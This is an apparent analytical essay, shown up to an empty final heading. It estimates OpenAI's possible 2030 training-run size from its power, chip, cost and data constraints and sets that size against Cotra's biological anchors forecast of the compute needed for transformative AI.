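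The same estimates explain why OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power supply:

| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | about 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | about 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | about 917,000 |

OpenAI's gigawatts roughly tripled each year, and computing power per gigawatt rose 25 percent in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025. Together these gains multiplied computing power by 3.7 in 2024 and 4.5 in 2025. A fleet of only H100s would supply about 690,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. The 2023 fleet fell short of that because it still contained many A100s, the H100's predecessor, while the 2025 fleet exceeded it because it included Blackwell chips. The 2023 per-gigawatt figure is rough, since rounding alone could put OpenAI's 0.2 gigawatts off by up to a quarter in either direction.

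The same effect will raise the computing power of the 2030 fleet. At Rubin's efficiency, a 16-fold increase in electrical power would multiply computing power by more than 40.

### Why published figures disagree

Published figures for the compute a gigawatt delivers can differ several times over without any being wrong, partly because they use different number formats. For example, NVIDIA rates the 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt Rubin data center at 2 zettaFLOP/s (2e21 FLOP/s) for inference in FP4, more than twelve times the 160 exaFLOP/s it gives for FP16. The FP4 figure also assumes the chips skip calculations involving zeros, a speedup that Chu and colleagues suspect may be purely marketing, as it was for earlier chips.

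The count of 40,000 chips is itself optimistic. It corresponds to 400,000 per gigawatt, against the 278,000 calculated above, because NVIDIA assumes that software will shift unused power between racks and let operators install up to 40 percent more chips. NVIDIA's published example is for inference, and in tests of that kind a Rubin rack could run on 101 kilowatts, less than half its rating. Training keeps the chips busier, and NVIDIA warns that it leaves less power to spare. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, allows 5 megawatts, probably including power for cooling, for 1,152 chips, or about 230,000 per gigawatt.

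Many of the smaller disagreements come from the difference between IT power and facility power. In the *Methodology* for its data center database, Epoch AI assumes by default that a facility needs 1.2 times its IT power if one of the largest cloud companies runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. The ratio is about 1.43 at the five Stargate sites with separate estimates, so a gigawatt of facility power there would deliver 5.8e27 FLOP with Blackwell and 1.2e28 with Rubin, both in FP8.

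An engineering post by NVIDIA goes further, leaving only 60 of every 100 megawatts from the grid for AI work. Cooling and other facility equipment take 20, losses in the racks take 10, and failures, restarts and saving backups take another 10. The last 10 represent lost time, which a 40 percent utilisation should already account for, so subtracting them too would be double counting.

Even the number of chips can be ambiguous. NVIDIA temporarily called its Rubin rack the NVL144, counting dies, before going back to NVL72, counting chips. A report that a site has 800,000 "chips" may therefore mean 800,000 dies, which is 400,000 chips.

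Together, these choices can change the estimate by a factor of about eight. At NVIDIA's figure of 400,000 Rubin chips per gigawatt, one gigawatt delivers 2.4e28 FLOP in 100 days, using FP8 at 40 percent utilisation. A gigawatt of facility power filled with Blackwell chips delivers 2.9e27 in FP16. Either figure would appear in a headline as what one gigawatt can do.

The figures below are for one gigawatt of IT power working for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation.

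| Hardware | H100-equivalents per GW (FP8) | Useful FLOP in FP8 | Useful FLOP in FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.69 million | 4.7e27 | 2.4e27 |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 0.92 million | 6.3e27 | 3.1e27 |
| Blackwell | 1.2 million | 8.3e27 | 4.1e27 |
| Rubin | 2.5 million | 1.7e28 | 3.8e27 |
| Rubin Ultra, as announced in 2025 | 3.7 million | 2.5e28 | no figure |

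## How large a training run could OpenAI do around 2030?

At Rubin's efficiency, 30 gigawatts running for 100 days would perform about 5e29 FLOP, about 24,000 times GPT-4's training compute. To do this, OpenAI would have to use every chip it rents to train a single model, which no AI company does.

The main reason OpenAI wouldn't use its whole fleet for one training run is that it has customers. Around a billion people use its products, and chips serving them can't train a model at the same time. Research also needs chips. Before a final run, a company runs many smaller experiments to find out which ideas still work at scale, generates synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from) and trains some models it never releases. Stopping this research for 100 days would leave OpenAI with little idea of what to train next. Some of the fleet, such as the Cerebras machines,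 will also be used only for inference.

### How OpenAI divides its computing

The best breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending is for 2024. Epoch AI built it from press reports on documents OpenAI showed investors that September, which included projections for the last quarter. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into about $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

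Final runs took only about $500 million of that. Denain and Wu (2026) put the share at 9.6 percent in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They also found shares of 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had just disclosed their R&D computing costs in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

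Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, but OpenAI's audited accounts suggest that R&D got somewhat more. Zitron (2026) reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D, which Zitron takes to be mostly training, and $6 billion for "cost of revenue", which is mainly the cost of serving customers. OpenAI also rented compute from other cloud companies that year and may have used it differently.

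Less data is available for 2026. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information, puts first-quarter R&D spending at $8.6 billion and cost of revenue, mainly inference, at $3.5 billion. R&D spending includes staff salaries and shares. Payments to Microsoft made up 55 percent of it in 2025. If the share was the same in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent about $4.7 billion on R&D computing that quarter.

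| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | about $4.7 billion | $3.5 billion | about 58% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

The Anthropic figures are Epoch AI's estimates, again from press reports. On these numbers, inference has grown from a quarter of OpenAI's computing to roughly 40 or 50 percent in two years. OpenAI had planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its 2025 total, so R&D has still been growing quickly in absolute terms.

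### How much of the fleet one run takes

Final runs took about 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024. But a final run lasts only a few months, and using 7 percent of a year's computing in 100 days would occupy about a quarter of the average fleet.

GPT-4.5 gives a more direct measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily during 2024, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000, it had around 210,000 midway through the run. GPT-4.5 therefore used between a fifth and a half of that fleet.

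GPT-4.5's training run was an unusually big commitment of compute. The next flagship, GPT-5, took less, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains. Training runs stayed modest while chip fleets grew. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known when the article appeared, took about 5e26 FLOP. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done that run in 100 days with about 4 percent of its chips.

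The evidence covers shares from a few percent to about half. For a large run in 2030, reasonable markers are 10 percent for a company that spreads its computing widely and 30 percent for one that commits as large a share to a single run as OpenAI did to GPT-4.5. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that a company could devote up to 80 percent of its capacity to training at the start of a large run, which looks too high given OpenAI's accounts since then.

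### The size of the run

One gigawatt of Rubin does 1.68e28 useful FLOP in 100 days, using FP8 and 40 percent utilisation. For 30 percent of a 30-gigawatt fleet, the sum is:

30 GW × 30% × 1.68e28 ≈ 1.5e29 FLOP

The same sum for the other shares and for the 15-gigawatt case gives this table.

| Share of the fleet | Power, 15 GW case | FLOP in 100 days | Power, 30 GW case | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
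| 10% | 1.5 GW | 2.5e28 | 3 GW | 5.0e28 |
| 30% | 4.5 GW | 7.6e28 | 9 GW | 1.5e29 |
| 100% | 15 GW | 2.5e29 | 30 GW | 5.0e29 |

If OpenAI meets its plan, a large training run would use about 5e28 to 2e29 FLOP. The upper end corresponds to using 30 percent of the fleet for 130 days, or 40 percent for 100 days. A 100-day run on the whole fleet would use about 5e29 FLOP, the most possible in that time. If OpenAI builds only half the planned capacity, each figure halves.

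The choice of chips could change these results by a factor of about 1.5. OpenAI would probably train on its newest chips, and the 30 percent run would reach 2.2e29 on Rubin Ultra at its announced speed. The table describes a run that starts at the end of 2030 and finishes in spring 2031. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily to 30 gigawatts, it would have about 26 gigawatts 100 days earlier, so a run that finished by the end of 2030 would be about an eighth smaller.

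### How other projections compare

In 2024, when the largest known training runs used less than 1e26 FLOP, Epoch AI concluded that runs could probably keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, reaching about 2e29 FLOP. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing.

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 FLOP and 27 megawatts. A 2e29 run is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, FP8 to halve power use again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. At Rubin's efficiency, 2e29 FLOP in 100 days takes about 12 gigawatts of IT power. But Llama's run lasted 72 days, so Epoch AI's would last 216, and over 216 days Rubin needs only 5.5 gigawatts, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

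In 2024, Epoch AI projected about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centers in the United States in 2030, of which the largest company might use 8 gigawatts for one training run. OpenAI now plans 30 gigawatts for itself, and a run of that size would use 27 percent of it.

Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) later forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would use 4 to 16 gigawatts. They started from training compute growing 4 to 5 times a year, and estimated that power would grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year after allowing for more efficient chips and slightly longer runs. On Rubin chips, 4 gigawatts would give about 6.7e28 FLOP in 100 days and 16 gigawatts about 2.7e29, or somewhat less if the forecast's power figures include cooling. Such a run would take up 13 to 53 percent of a 30-gigawatt fleet. With 15 gigawatts, OpenAI could not power a 16-gigawatt run even if it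 stopped everything else.

Epoch AI's article on decentralized training gives a lower figure, 5e28 FLOP from 10 gigawatts in about 100 days. The table's method gives 1.7e29 FLOP for the same power, 3.4 times as much. A factor of two comes from the chips, because the table assumes Rubin and Epoch AI assumed Blackwell. Most of the rest arises because Epoch AI assumed a lower utilisation, 30 percent, and counted the power of whole facilities.

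All these projections assume that growth continues at its past pace, which is their most doubtful assumption. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year through 2025. Thirty gigawatts of Rubin chips would supply about 74 million H100-equivalents, 42 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or growth of 2.1 times a year. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, they would reach 5e29 in five years, and one run would need OpenAI's entire planned fleet for 100 days. Growth in run size therefore has to slow in the late 2020s, or runs have to last much longer, even if OpenAI meets its plan.

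### How long a run can usefully last

The simplest way to get a bigger run from the same chips is to run them for longer. Since 2020, the length of the largest language-model runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that extending runs stops being worthwhile at around 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and that the trend would reach this limit in 2027.

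The limit comes from the cost of locking in old methods. A developer who wants a finished model on a given date, and chooses a run of T years, has to settle on its algorithms and chips T years before that date. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3 times a year and the improvement in chips for a given price at 1.35 times, which multiply to about 4.05. In a simple version of the argument, the value of the run is proportional to:

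T × 4.05^(−T)

A longer run gets more chip time but uses older technology. The product of these two factors is largest when the run lasts T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median.

An 8.6-month run on OpenAI's 30-gigawatt fleet would come to about 4e29 FLOP at a 30 percent share and 1.3e29 at 10 percent, 2.6 times the 100-day figures. By the same formula, though, the longer run would be worth only 1.4 times as much as a 100-day run ending on the same day, because the shorter run would start later, with better methods. At a 30 percent share, that gain would take five more months of 9 gigawatts. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall to under 6 months.

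The formula is somewhat too strict, since developers can add new chips during a run. But they also want to release models often. Epoch AI and EPRI expect runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20 percent a year through 2030. Starting from 100 days in 2025, runs would last roughly 160 to 250 days in 2030.

### Training across several sites

OpenAI's largest planned campus, PORTS-Pike in Ohio, might have about 4.4 gigawatts running at the end of 2030. That would be enough for the 10 percent run in the 30-gigawatt case and roughly enough for the 30 percent run in the 15-gigawatt case. OpenAI might have 12 gigawatts by then across all the campuses it has named and dated. A 9-gigawatt run would need about three quarters of that, so it would have to span several states.

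Developers can do this by giving each site a complete copy of the model. In each training step, every site processes its own part of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. The sites then exchange gradients and all make the same adjustment. Google used this approach across neighbouring buildings for Gemini 2.5, and NVIDIA has tested it on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart.

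Sites sharing a training run must exchange gradients quickly compared with the time they spend computing them. Epoch AI considered a 10-gigawatt run split among 23 sites beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by a 4,800-kilometre loop of optical fibre. The AI model had 72 trillion parameters, far more than any known today. Each batch contained 1.1 billion tokens and took 4.8 seconds to process. Exchanging the gradients took about 0.22 seconds on links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. At worst, this would add five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the chips.

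Splitting one training run across distant sites is physically possible and affordable. The engineering and permitting are harder, because every link between sites can fail and each state has its own permits. A single campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need constant communication between chips. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to split a run across distant sites mostly when it needs more than 10 gigawatts. A 9-gigawatt run would be close to that threshold.

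Data transfer speeds and delays also limit the size of a training run, but these limits are higher. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between data centers would allow runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. Delays inside a training cluster, where some steps must happen one after another, would cap runs at 3e30 FLOP or higher.

### Training data

Data is a closer limit. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, counting the parameters that the model uses for each token. Under a rule known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, developers get the most from a given amount of computation by using around 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give:

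FLOP ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

Epoch AI estimates that the public web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. That would support a run of about 7.5e28 FLOP by the formula, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 8e28. The 5e28 run in the table needs around 410 trillion tokens, the 1.5e29 run 710 trillion, and the full-fleet run 1,300 trillion. The largest datasets that developers had described by 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens.

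Epoch AI estimated that including images, audio and video would bring the training data available in 2030 to the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, enough for runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The plausible 2030 runs are at the low end of that FLOP range, which leaves little spare data if much of the material turns out to be poor.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter may also be out of date. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and such models work best with more data for the same computation. The 10-gigawatt example uses 2,000 trillion tokens for a run of 5e28 FLOP, five times what the formula gives. At that ratio, a 1.5e29 FLOP run would use about 3,500 trillion tokens, seven times the text on the public web. Developers can train on the same text several times or build a larger model than the rule recommends, but they lose some efficiency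 either way. They can also generate synthetic data, but that takes chips the run could have used.

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit the size of training runs before data did. Now that OpenAI alone plans 30 gigawatts, that seems less certain for runs that learn mainly from text.

### Chip supply

The 9-gigawatt run would need about 2.5 million Rubin chips, or 22 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but the world's stock tripled that year. If OpenAI's 74 million H100-equivalents were a third of the stock in 2030, the world would need about 220 million, which would require growth of 62 percent a year. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year. The plan fits within that range, but it assumes OpenAI would have a much larger share than the 10 to 15 percent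 it had in 2025.

The main difficulty is competition for that share. 鲍 and 张 report that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that supply met only about 70 percent of demand. Anthropic is growing at least as fast as OpenAI. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that if the two companies hold a fifth of the world's AI computing power and keep growing a third faster than the rest, they will have about 80 percent within five years. Their growth would then depend on how fast the world can make chips. Continuing fourfold growth after that would require global spending on AI hardware to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

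### Spending the chips on something else

Even if OpenAI has the chips, power and data for a very large training run, it may prefer to use its computing capacity for something else. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, though larger initial runs still help.

The most important of these techniques is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts is inference, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for ordinary training and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. If the 1.5e29 FLOP run spent half its chip time on reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, average utilisation would fall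 from 40 to 25 percent and the run would total about 9.5e28 FLOP. The model might well be better despite the lower total, which is a weakness of FLOP as a measure of what a run achieves. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across sites than ordinary training.

In early 2025, developers were increasing compute for reinforcement learning so fast that they expected to hit the limits of their fleets within one or two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. By 2030, reinforcement learning will probably compete with ordinary training for chips.

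Inference also competes with training for chips. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). AI agents, which work on long tasks and use many tokens, can use any chips that become free, and a company that already has a good model may earn more by running more copies of it than by training a better one.

At OpenAI's 2025 cost of about $14 billion per gigawatt per year, using 9 gigawatts for 100 days would cost about $35 billion. OpenAI can afford that if its plans hold. In a presentation prepared in July for a computing deal, OpenAI projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, Stan reports. The run would cost about 10 percent of that revenue, compared with about 13 percent for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024.

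However, the same chips could be serving paying customers. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $3.5 billion on serving customers and brought in $5.7 billion. At that rate, it would give up about $56 billion in sales by using 9 gigawatts for the run, and about $19 billion by using 3 gigawatts. If demand for tokens still exceeds supply in 2030, a run using 10 percent of the fleet looks more likely than one using 30 percent, unless OpenAI expects the bigger model to be worth tens of billions of dollars more.

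## Is that enough by the biological anchors estimate?

If OpenAI meets its plan, its large training run around 2030 would use roughly 1e29 FLOP. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI as a probability distribution. OpenAI's run would exceed about 18 percent of that distribution at the pace of algorithmic progress she assumed, and about 40 percent at the faster pace researchers have measured since. Even at the faster pace, it would be about 25 times too small to reach the median.

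### From the brain's speed to a training run

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the report's key assumption in the Alignment Newsletter as the claim that a neural network that does about as much computation as a human brain is likely to be transformative. Cotra therefore had to estimate how fast the brain computes. A human brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating one signal takes about one operation, the brain does between 1e13 and 2e15 FLOP/s. Cotra's central estimate is 1e15. A single H100 has a peak speed of about twice that in FP8, so on this estimate running a brain-sized model already takes little compute, while training it takes much more.

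Cotra expected 2020 network designs to be less efficient than the brain. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of reading, talking or acting a person does in one second. She estimated the model's size at about 3e14 parameters from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and about four times as many as in the 72-trillion-parameter model that Epoch AI imagined spreading across 23 sites.

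The size of the training run then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with model size. Cotra fitted this formula to existing networks and got roughly 1,700 × P^0.8. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience one example must contain to show whether the model did well.

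She worked through a small case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Each example is an hour of play. She assumed the model would need to be somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3e9 parameters running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second:

1e11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

That is about GPT-4's training compute. A training run that size would have cost around $200 million in 2020, which Cotra thought was enough to explain why nobody had done one.

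### The neural-network anchors

H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A prediction of the next word can be checked almost immediately, but it might take years to tell whether a model is running a company well. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection produced that ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so training for it might need examples of similar length.

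She also gave reasons why much shorter examples might be enough. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as adults do when they praise children for doing their homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them into long plans. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota beat strong human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes, though a match lasts about twenty minutes.

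Cotra could not settle on a value for H, so she used three anchors that share the same brain-sized model and differ only in H. In the short-horizon anchor, the typical example lasts 32 seconds and the median requirement is 1e31 FLOP. The figures are 8.8 hours and 3e34 FLOP for the medium horizon, and a year and 1e38 FLOP for the long horizon. Putting middle values into the formula gives 2e38 FLOP for the long horizon, close to her median, but 2e32 FLOP for the short horizon, about 20 times her median. She combined whole probability distributions instead of single values, so we should not expect an exact match.

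### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does between birth and about age 32, which is 1e9 seconds at 1e15 FLOP/s, or 1e24 FLOP. GPT-4's training used about twenty times that. Cotra multiplied the 1e24 FLOP by 1,000 because models in 2020 needed far more experience than people do, and because babies may be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and language that a network has to learn from scratch. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. The multiplication gave a median of 1e27 FLOP, which rose to about 1e28 after the correction described below.

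For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but reduced the parameters to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that natural selection shaped compact instructions for growing a brain, without selecting each connection separately. The median estimate is 3e33 FLOP. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. If they could, training a mouse-sized one to learn new video games should have cost only a few million dollars, and nobody had done it. She found the anchor more plausible as a rough guide to how much of a larger model's training needs long examples.

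The evolution anchor adds up all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors and the animals living alongside them. Animals have had neurons for roughly 600 million years, or about 1e16 seconds. Cotra took the typical creature over that time to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 1e4 FLOP/s, and assumed 1e21 of them alive at once:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

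Cotra thought researchers could probably use less compute than this, since natural populations were much larger than selection needed and survival is a noisy test of ability. A forum post, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, argues that the estimate may be too low, because rerunning evolution would also mean simulating the animals' environment, which might take more compute than simulating their brains. Cotra thought the brains would probably take most of the compute but was not confident. That uncertainty weakens the case for using the anchor as an upper limit, as some readers do.

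### The combined distribution

Some of these curves gave a real chance that training runs companies could already afford in 2020 would be enough. Cotra thought that if so little computation sufficed, somebody would already have used it to make a fortune. So she ruled out everything below 1e23 FLOP, the size of the largest run of 2019, and reduced the probability of amounts between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's.

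She then gave each anchor a weight, the probability that it describes the smallest sufficient run:

| Anchor | Median requirement (2020-algorithm FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
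| More than any anchor | none | 10% | 100% |

Cotra called the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" that errs on the side of caution, and gave an 80 percent chance that the compute it implies, or less, would be enough. She considered the medium-horizon anchor the most likely, because the shortcuts she had listed could plausibly cut a horizon of months to hours or days. These probabilities are judgements, and she wrote that others could reasonably choose differently, for example by giving the long-horizon anchor's compute or less only a one-in-three chance of being enough.

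The median falls within the medium-horizon anchor, but its exact value depends on how wide the curves are. If they are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, her corrections, which remove 30 percent of the lifetime anchor and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor, imply standard deviations of about 3.5 and 4.5 orders of magnitude. Using 4.5 for the other two neural-network anchors, 3 for the genome anchor, whose curve is narrower, and 5 for evolution puts the median near 1.5e35 FLOP.

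The shares of her distribution below come from this reconstruction. They could easily be off by five percentage points, though making the neural-network curves a third narrower changes them by only about three points.

### How the requirement falls over time

Better algorithms lower all of these figures, though by less for anchors that already assume efficient learning. Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She capped the total gain after 2020 at a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000 for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10,000 for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

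She said in the report that she had researched this part of the model least. The image-recognition study she relied on implied a halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower pace because researchers had been able to work on that study's benchmark directly, and because a transformative model might need progress on several separate problems at once.

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares Ajeya Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.3-fold a year, with the 3-fold a year that Epoch AI measured. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks. It is fastest on hard tasks, where plenty of improvements remain, and slower on tasks that have become easy, such as matching a 2012 image classifier.

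The newer measurements are still rough. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares successive Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at equal training compute. The individual comparisons range from no improvement to about 10 times a year, with a best guess of 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to identify where the gains came from. Using only part of the model for each token reduced the compute needed by a factor of two or three, and five other well-known changes to network design and training together reduced it by a factor of less than 1.5. With another factor of two for uncounted tricks, the total is about 9, while threefold progress a year for six years would give 729. Either most of the gain came from elsewhere, such as better data or longer memory, or the measured rate is too high.

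### What Cotra changed in 2022

Cotra's 2020 model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by around 2040 and 60 percent by 2050.

Her estimate changed mainly because she set a lower bar for what counts as transformative, found it more likely that training on short examples would be enough, and saw AI advance surprisingly fast. The second reason moves weight from the table's long-horizon anchor towards its short-horizon one. She also saw reasons for delay, including regulation and the very large investments involved.

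A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that it omitted the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are evidence against the neural-network anchors. For a model with 3e14 parameters, Cotra's formula gives only about two examples per parameter, whereas the optimum under those laws is 20 tokens per parameter. If a token counts as one example, the compute requirements of the neural-network anchors rise roughly tenfold.

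The latest figures from Cotra that Alexander cites in his 2026 review are those from 2022. He supposes that her timelines have shortened further since then.

### A 1e29 run against the anchors

At the pace Cotra assumes, ten years of algorithmic progress multiply a training run's effective compute by 7 under the lifetime anchor, 10 under the short-horizon and genome anchors, and 32 under the rest. A 1e29 FLOP run in 2030 is therefore equivalent to between 7e29 and 3e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

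At threefold a year the conversion is the same for every anchor:

1e29 × 3^10 = 1e29 × 59,049 ≈ 6e33 FLOP

| Anchor | 1e29 run at Cotra's pace, relative to the median | 1e29 run at threefold a year, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 70 times above | 600,000 times above |
| Short horizon | 10 times below | 600 times above |
| Genome | 3,000 times below | 2 times above |
| Medium horizon | 9,000 times below | 5 times below |
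| Long horizon | 30 million times below | 17,000 times below |
| Evolution | 30 billion times below | 17 million times below |

With the slower progress, the run exceeds the median of only the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave 5 percent. It also exceeds the lower parts of the other anchors' distributions, so in total about 18 percent of her probability lies below the run. With threefold progress, the run easily exceeds the median of the short-horizon anchor and narrowly exceeds that of the genome anchor. It comes within a factor of five of the median of the medium-horizon anchor, which she thought most likely, and about 40 percent of her probability lies below the run.

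No plausible pace of progress would bring a 2030 training run to the long-horizon or evolution anchors. Algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 8-fold a year for the whole decade to reach the long-horizon median, and 16-fold to reach the evolution median. Reaching the medium-horizon median would take 3.5-fold growth a year, and reaching the midpoint of the whole distribution about 4.2-fold, both within the range of current estimates of algorithmic progress.

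### How far the answer moves

The table gives the share of Cotra's probability that lies below three runs: 10 percent of a 15-gigawatt fleet for 100 days, the round figure of 1e29, and the whole 30-gigawatt fleet for 100 days. That share depends less on the size of the run than one might expect.

| Run in 2030 | Cotra's pace | 3 times a year | 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5e28 FLOP | 15% | 36% | 45% |
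| 1e29 FLOP | 18% | 40% | 49% |
| 5e29 FLOP | 22% | 45% | 53% |

The largest run here uses 20 times as much computation as the smallest but gains only 7 to 9 percentage points, because Cotra spread her probability over so many orders of magnitude. Raising her rate of progress to threefold a year adds more than 20 points. At that rate, finishing a run a year later helps as much as tripling its size. Sixfold progress a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, would put the 1e29 run above 60 percent of her distribution. The 16-month halving time from the image-recognition study, without her downward adjustment, would put that run above 24 percent.

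Her limits on total progress also make a large difference. Threefold progress per year would have used up the factor of 100 allowed for the short-horizon anchor before the end of 2024. If the limits are right and progress reached them sooner than she expected, her distribution gives only about a 27 percent chance that the 1e29 run is enough. Gains measured on benchmarks since 2020 already appear to exceed her smallest limits, but she set those limits for transformative AI.

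The weights could move the answer as far in either direction. At threefold progress:

- doubling the short-horizon anchor's weight to 40 percent, at the expense of the long-horizon and evolution anchors and the chance that no anchor suffices, raises the share from 40 to about 50 percent;
- giving the long-horizon anchor 40 percent, evolution 15 and the chance that no anchor suffices another 15, with most of the remainder on the medium horizon, lowers it to a little over 20 percent;
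- keeping Cotra's weights but raising the three neural-network requirements tenfold, as the Chinchilla laws suggest, lowers it to about 35 percent.

Cotra's correction for runs that were already affordable also needs updating. After five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP equals about 1.2e29 with 2020 algorithms, well above the lifetime anchor's median. About 12 percent of her distribution lies below that level, and AI has not made the economy grow ten times faster. Removing that part, as she did with the runs of 2019, lowers the share covered by the 1e29 run from 40 to about 32 percent. The full correction is probably too large, because a model could be capable enough for some years before the effect appeared in growth statistics.

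### Yudkowsky's objection

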